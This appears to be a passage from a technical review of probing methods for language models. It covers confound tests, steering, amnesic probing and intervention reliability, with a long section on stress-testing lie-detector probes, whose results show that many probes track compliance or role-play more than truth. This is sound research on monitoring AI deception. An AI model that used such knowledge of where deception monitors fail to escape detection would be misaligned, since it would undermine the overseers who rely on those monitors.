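Mishra and colleagues conclude that the direction is largely robust to style. This somewhat overstates its robustness, because a probe at 0.775 is only 0.275 above chance, and the change of style removed about a third of that margin. They also chose the best layer separately for each test set. Other ways of choosing it gave average losses from 0.080 to 0.160. Training on all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles, which suggests that part of the original direction worked only for textbook prose.

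The large drop on MedMCQA is harder to explain. Rewriting 100 of its questions in the format of MedQA barely changed the score (0.559, compared with 0.561 before), and the combined effects of style and specialty are too small to account for the drop. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect the way the exam's wrong answers were written. The models may also be less able to answer these questions. A probe trained on MedMCQA scored only 0.607 on MedQA, so the problem also arises when MedMCQA is the training set. This doesn't rule out the second explanation, because questions that the models can't answer would also make poor training data.

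Good transfer doesn't rule out a confound that works the same way in every subgroup. In the medical data, all four styles use the same correct and wrong answers. If the wrong answers are less probable as text, they may well remain less probable after rewriting, and a probe that tracks probability would then transfer between styles.

### Reversing the confound

A stricter test uses data in which the nuisance variable favours the wrong answer. Suppose truth separates a probe's scores by A and the nuisance variable separates them by B. The total separation is A + B in training data where the two always agree, and A − B in test data where they always disagree. An AUROC below 0.5 on the test data therefore shows that the probe responds more to the nuisance variable than to truth. An AUROC above 0.5 shows only that A is larger than B, so the nuisance variable may still affect the probe's scores.

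*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) used this approach on probes for lying. It counted a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a character who would believe the statement. This definition is a choice about what a lie detector is for. A probe that follows the character's beliefs fails by it, although such a probe might be useful for studying role-play.

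The researchers collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs. Five characters come from the real world, such as a flat-earther, five from fiction, such as a Party member from *1984*, and five from history, such as a medieval physician. The instructions named the character but didn't dictate any answers. For example, a model playing an astronomer who follows Ptolemy had to decide how to answer whether the Earth travels around the Sun each year. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as assistants and incorrectly in character, and one researcher checked the results by hand.

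In these data, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both a true and a false answer after the same character prompt. For instance, the conspiracy theorist's prompt precedes both the statement that the Moon landing was real and the statement that the government filmed it in Hollywood.

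The shared prompt also reverses two other associations. A true answer is normally the more probable one, but after the conspiracy theorist's prompt it is less probable than the false one. It also disobeys the instruction to play the character. To study such effects separately, the researchers built three smaller tests in which truth always conflicts with one chosen variable:

- Likelihood: a quiz awards points for wrong answers until the model expects to give another wrong one.
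- Persona belief: the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 times 6 is 13 but need not say so.
- Compliance: the correct answer to a sum breaks a formatting rule, and a wrong answer follows it. If the rule requires square brackets, the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]" for 7 + 6.

They ran eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new one. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

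| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood reversed | Persona belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest (classifier) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
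| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful (main direction of difference) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
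| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe based on the follow-up question "Did you lie?" scored 0.901 when the two answers followed separate prompts, but only 0.328 when both followed the same character prompt. The high score was therefore poor evidence that the probe detects lies. Perhaps the model answers the follow-up question in character, so when it plays a conspiracy theorist, it treats a true statement about the Moon landing as a lie.

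Half of the answers in the shared-prompt data come from a different prompt than the one they now follow, which might lower any probe's score. Von Klinski and colleagues checked this by placing both answers after the assistant prompt instead. The follow-up probe then scored 0.991, and the ten probes averaged 0.798, compared with 0.676 after the character prompts. The mismatch alone therefore doesn't explain the failures. But the high scores don't validate the probes, because the true answer is again the more likely and more compliant one.

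Compliance had the largest effect. Eight of the nine earlier versions scored between 0.032 and 0.393, so they generally ranked obedient wrong answers above disobedient correct ones. The ninth scored 0.956, but only 0.196 with separate prompts and 0.000 when persona belief conflicted with truth, so its direction seems largely reversed.

Two results complicate the explanation that the probes learned compliance from their training data. The probe trained on plain statements scored only 0.070, even though those statements contain no instructions to obey. This looks more like distortion from a variable that is constant in training, or an overlap between the truth and compliance directions. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 on the formatting test but 0.901 with the shared character prompt, so following a formatting rule and staying in character may affect a probe quite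 differently.

The new probe's training data include questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, a question may ask whether oxygen has the symbol O and tell the model to answer "No" regardless. The data contain both answers, labeled by their truth. Truth therefore conflicts with compliance, and with likelihood too, because the model assigns more than 99 percent of the probability to the obedient answer. The probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are thus the intended result of its training, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge.

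The character data are a better test because the new probe's training data contain no characters. The probe scored 0.976 on Llama with the shared prompt, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. This test is not fully independent, since the shared prompt also reverses likelihood and compliance. The probe did worst on fictional characters. For the British wizard, it scored 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3, possibly because the models' training text describes such worlds in detail and the models mix fictional facts with real ones.

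Much of the improvement over the original truth probe came simply from taking the activation at the marker that ends the reply instead of at the last token of the statement. This raised the probe's score with the shared prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Putting the statements in chat format left it at 0.885, and adding the questions with conflicting instructions raised it to 0.976. On the compliance test, however, nearly all the gain came from the conflicting instructions, since the probe scored 0.105 without those questions and 1.000 with them.

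A probe can pass tests for several named confounds and still fail in another setting. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 with separate prompts, but only 0.171 with the shared character prompt. Something other than the three tested variables, or a form of them that the tests didn't capture, must have reversed its ranking.

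### Steering along a mixed direction

A direction can pass these tests even if the network does not use it. Interventions can check whether the network uses it, but a nuisance variable can distort their results too.

Suppose a network's output changes by g for each unit of movement along the truth direction u and by k for each unit along the length direction v. Steering along 2u + 2.4v then changes the output by 2g + 2.4k. If the output depends on length and not on truth, g is zero and the whole effect comes from the movement along v. The usual control, steering along random directions, wouldn't reveal that the effect comes from length, because random directions are almost at right angles to both u and v.

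A more useful control is to steer along the nuisance direction alone, then along the probe's direction with the nuisance component removed. Repeating the intervention in each subgroup also helps, as with the direction for "mine" in Othello-GPT.

Exchanging activations between inputs can be misleading even if the data contain no nuisance variable. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes a finding by Makelov and colleagues that such an intervention can change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway. Suppose a network's activations have two entries. The first is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. A researcher takes a true sentence's activation, (1, 0), and replaces its component along the direction (1, 1) with that of a false sentence's activation, (−1, 0). The result is (0,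 −1). Because the second entry is no longer 0, the output changes as if it depended on the truth value, although it normally doesn't.

### Amnesic probing

A researcher can also remove a property from a network's activations and see whether the network does worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. They used repeated probes (INLP) to remove grammatical properties from its last layer, then measured how accurately it predicted words from the altered activations.

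Two controls help test whether deleting a property's directions lowers accuracy because the network has lost that property. The first deletes the same number of random directions, because any large deletion can do damage. The second supplies the correct value of the deleted property as a separate input and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the lost property can account for the damage. If it doesn't, the deletion must have removed something else that the network needed.

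| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions | After giving the property back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Types of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
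| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly before any property was removed. A probe could easily find phrase boundaries, but removing the information about them did not hurt word prediction, so the last step of prediction apparently doesn't depend on it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from removing the property (a rank correlation of 0.085), though six is a small sample for a correlation.

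The results for parts of speech are good evidence that the output depends on the removed information, because random deletion did far less damage. The evidence for grammatical dependencies is much weaker. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves very little information of any kind, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. When the model had to predict masked words instead, accuracy was 4.67 percent after either deletion.

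Giving the property back is a limited control when there is a confound. If the removed directions encode both truth and length, and the two are strongly associated, supplying the correct truth value also gives the retrained layer a good deal of information about length. Accuracy could then recover even if the network had needed only length. If truth and length coincide completely, the control can't distinguish them. Retraining also improves accuracy on its own, and Elazar and colleagues found a gain of 3 to 4 points when they supplied the properties without removing anything.

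### Removing one direction is not enough

Many studies remove only the probe's own direction and measure the change in performance. Jiang argues that neither a large drop nor the absence of one shows whether the network needs the property, because the property usually survives the removal.

Suppose a network stores a label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first entry. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry. If the rest of the network uses the first entry, its performance collapses even though y is still there. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change, even though the network depends on y.

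Jiang tested small networks of five types on three tasks: tracking whether a string has an odd number of ones, combining permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Four training runs for each combination gave 60 cases. After removing one direction, Jiang trained a new probe, and its accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original probe's in 58 cases. One transformer trained on brackets lost close to a third of its accuracy after the removal, but the new probe was still perfect.

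The large drop still shows that the network relied on the direction, since removing random directions with similar variance had almost no effect. But the removed direction may also have carried a nuisance variable, so the result doesn't show that the network needed the property itself or that removing the property caused the drop.

To test whether a property was necessary, Jiang removed directions until a new probe performed at chance or 100 directions were gone, then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. For the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, removing one direction had reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 percent. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78 to 98 percent in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while removing random sets reduced it by less than 4 percent. The properties that had looked irrelevant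 were therefore nearly essential, or shared their directions with something that was.

That second possibility remains open because repeated probing also removes features correlated with the target, as Kumar and colleagues showed. Removing random directions controls for the size of the deletion but not for the loss of correlated features. A stricter control would remove the same number of directions, found by probing for a nuisance variable. The deletion was also often incomplete. After Jiang removed 100 of the 128 dimensions from the activations of one type of network, a new probe still distinguished odd from even with 86 percent accuracy.

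A researcher who intervenes only at the layer where the probe is most accurate could miss the layer where the network is most sensitive to the intervention. In Pythia-160M, a small language model that Jiang fine-tuned on brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11 (98.8 percent), but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7 (30.2 percentage points).

The same check applies to removing a nuisance variable. If a truth probe still works after a researcher deletes one direction for length, it may still be using length. To rule that out, the researcher first has to show that a newly trained length probe fails.

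### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention should change the target property fully and leave other properties alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) calls these qualities completeness and selectivity. It measures them with validation probes, which are separate from the probes that guide the intervention.

Completeness is 1 minus the distance between a validation probe's prediction after an intervention and the goal, as a share of the largest possible distance. If the intervention should change a subject from singular to plural, the goal is a probability of 1 for "plural". A probe that gives 0.9 is 0.1 from the goal, and the largest possible distance is 1, so completeness is 0.9. If the intervention should erase number, the goal is a probability of 0.5 for each value. A probe that still gives one of them 0.9 is 0.4 from the goal, and the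 largest possible distance is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in a validation probe's predictions for another property, also as a share of the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low.

Canby and colleagues tested this on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The verb must agree with "boy", the target, not with "keys", the nuisance. In ordinary text, the two nouns' grammatical numbers can be associated. They left this association in the data for the intervention but removed it from the data for the validation probes, so that the probes could detect a change in the wrong noun's number. The table gives results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

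| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving activations to the other side of INLP's classifiers (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Small changes that reverse a nonlinear probe's output (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Erasing with INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Erasing a small subspace (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger interventions changed the target feature more completely, but they also changed the other noun's number more. The strongest interventions had the largest effect on BERT's choice of verb, but that effect is ambiguous because part of it might come from the change to the nuisance variable. No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear methods such as FGSM did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12.

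The low completeness of erasure may be partly an artefact. The subject of a real sentence always has a grammatical number, so the validation probes were never trained on activations like the erased ones, and their confident predictions may be weak evidence that the erasure was incomplete. Canby and colleagues suggest this explanation, and for this reason they prefer changing a property to another real value over erasing it.

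Their selectivity score covers only one other property. An intervention on truth could change topic, probability or compliance while leaving sentence length unchanged. A researcher therefore needs a validation probe for each suspected nuisance variable, trained on data in which that variable is independent of the label.
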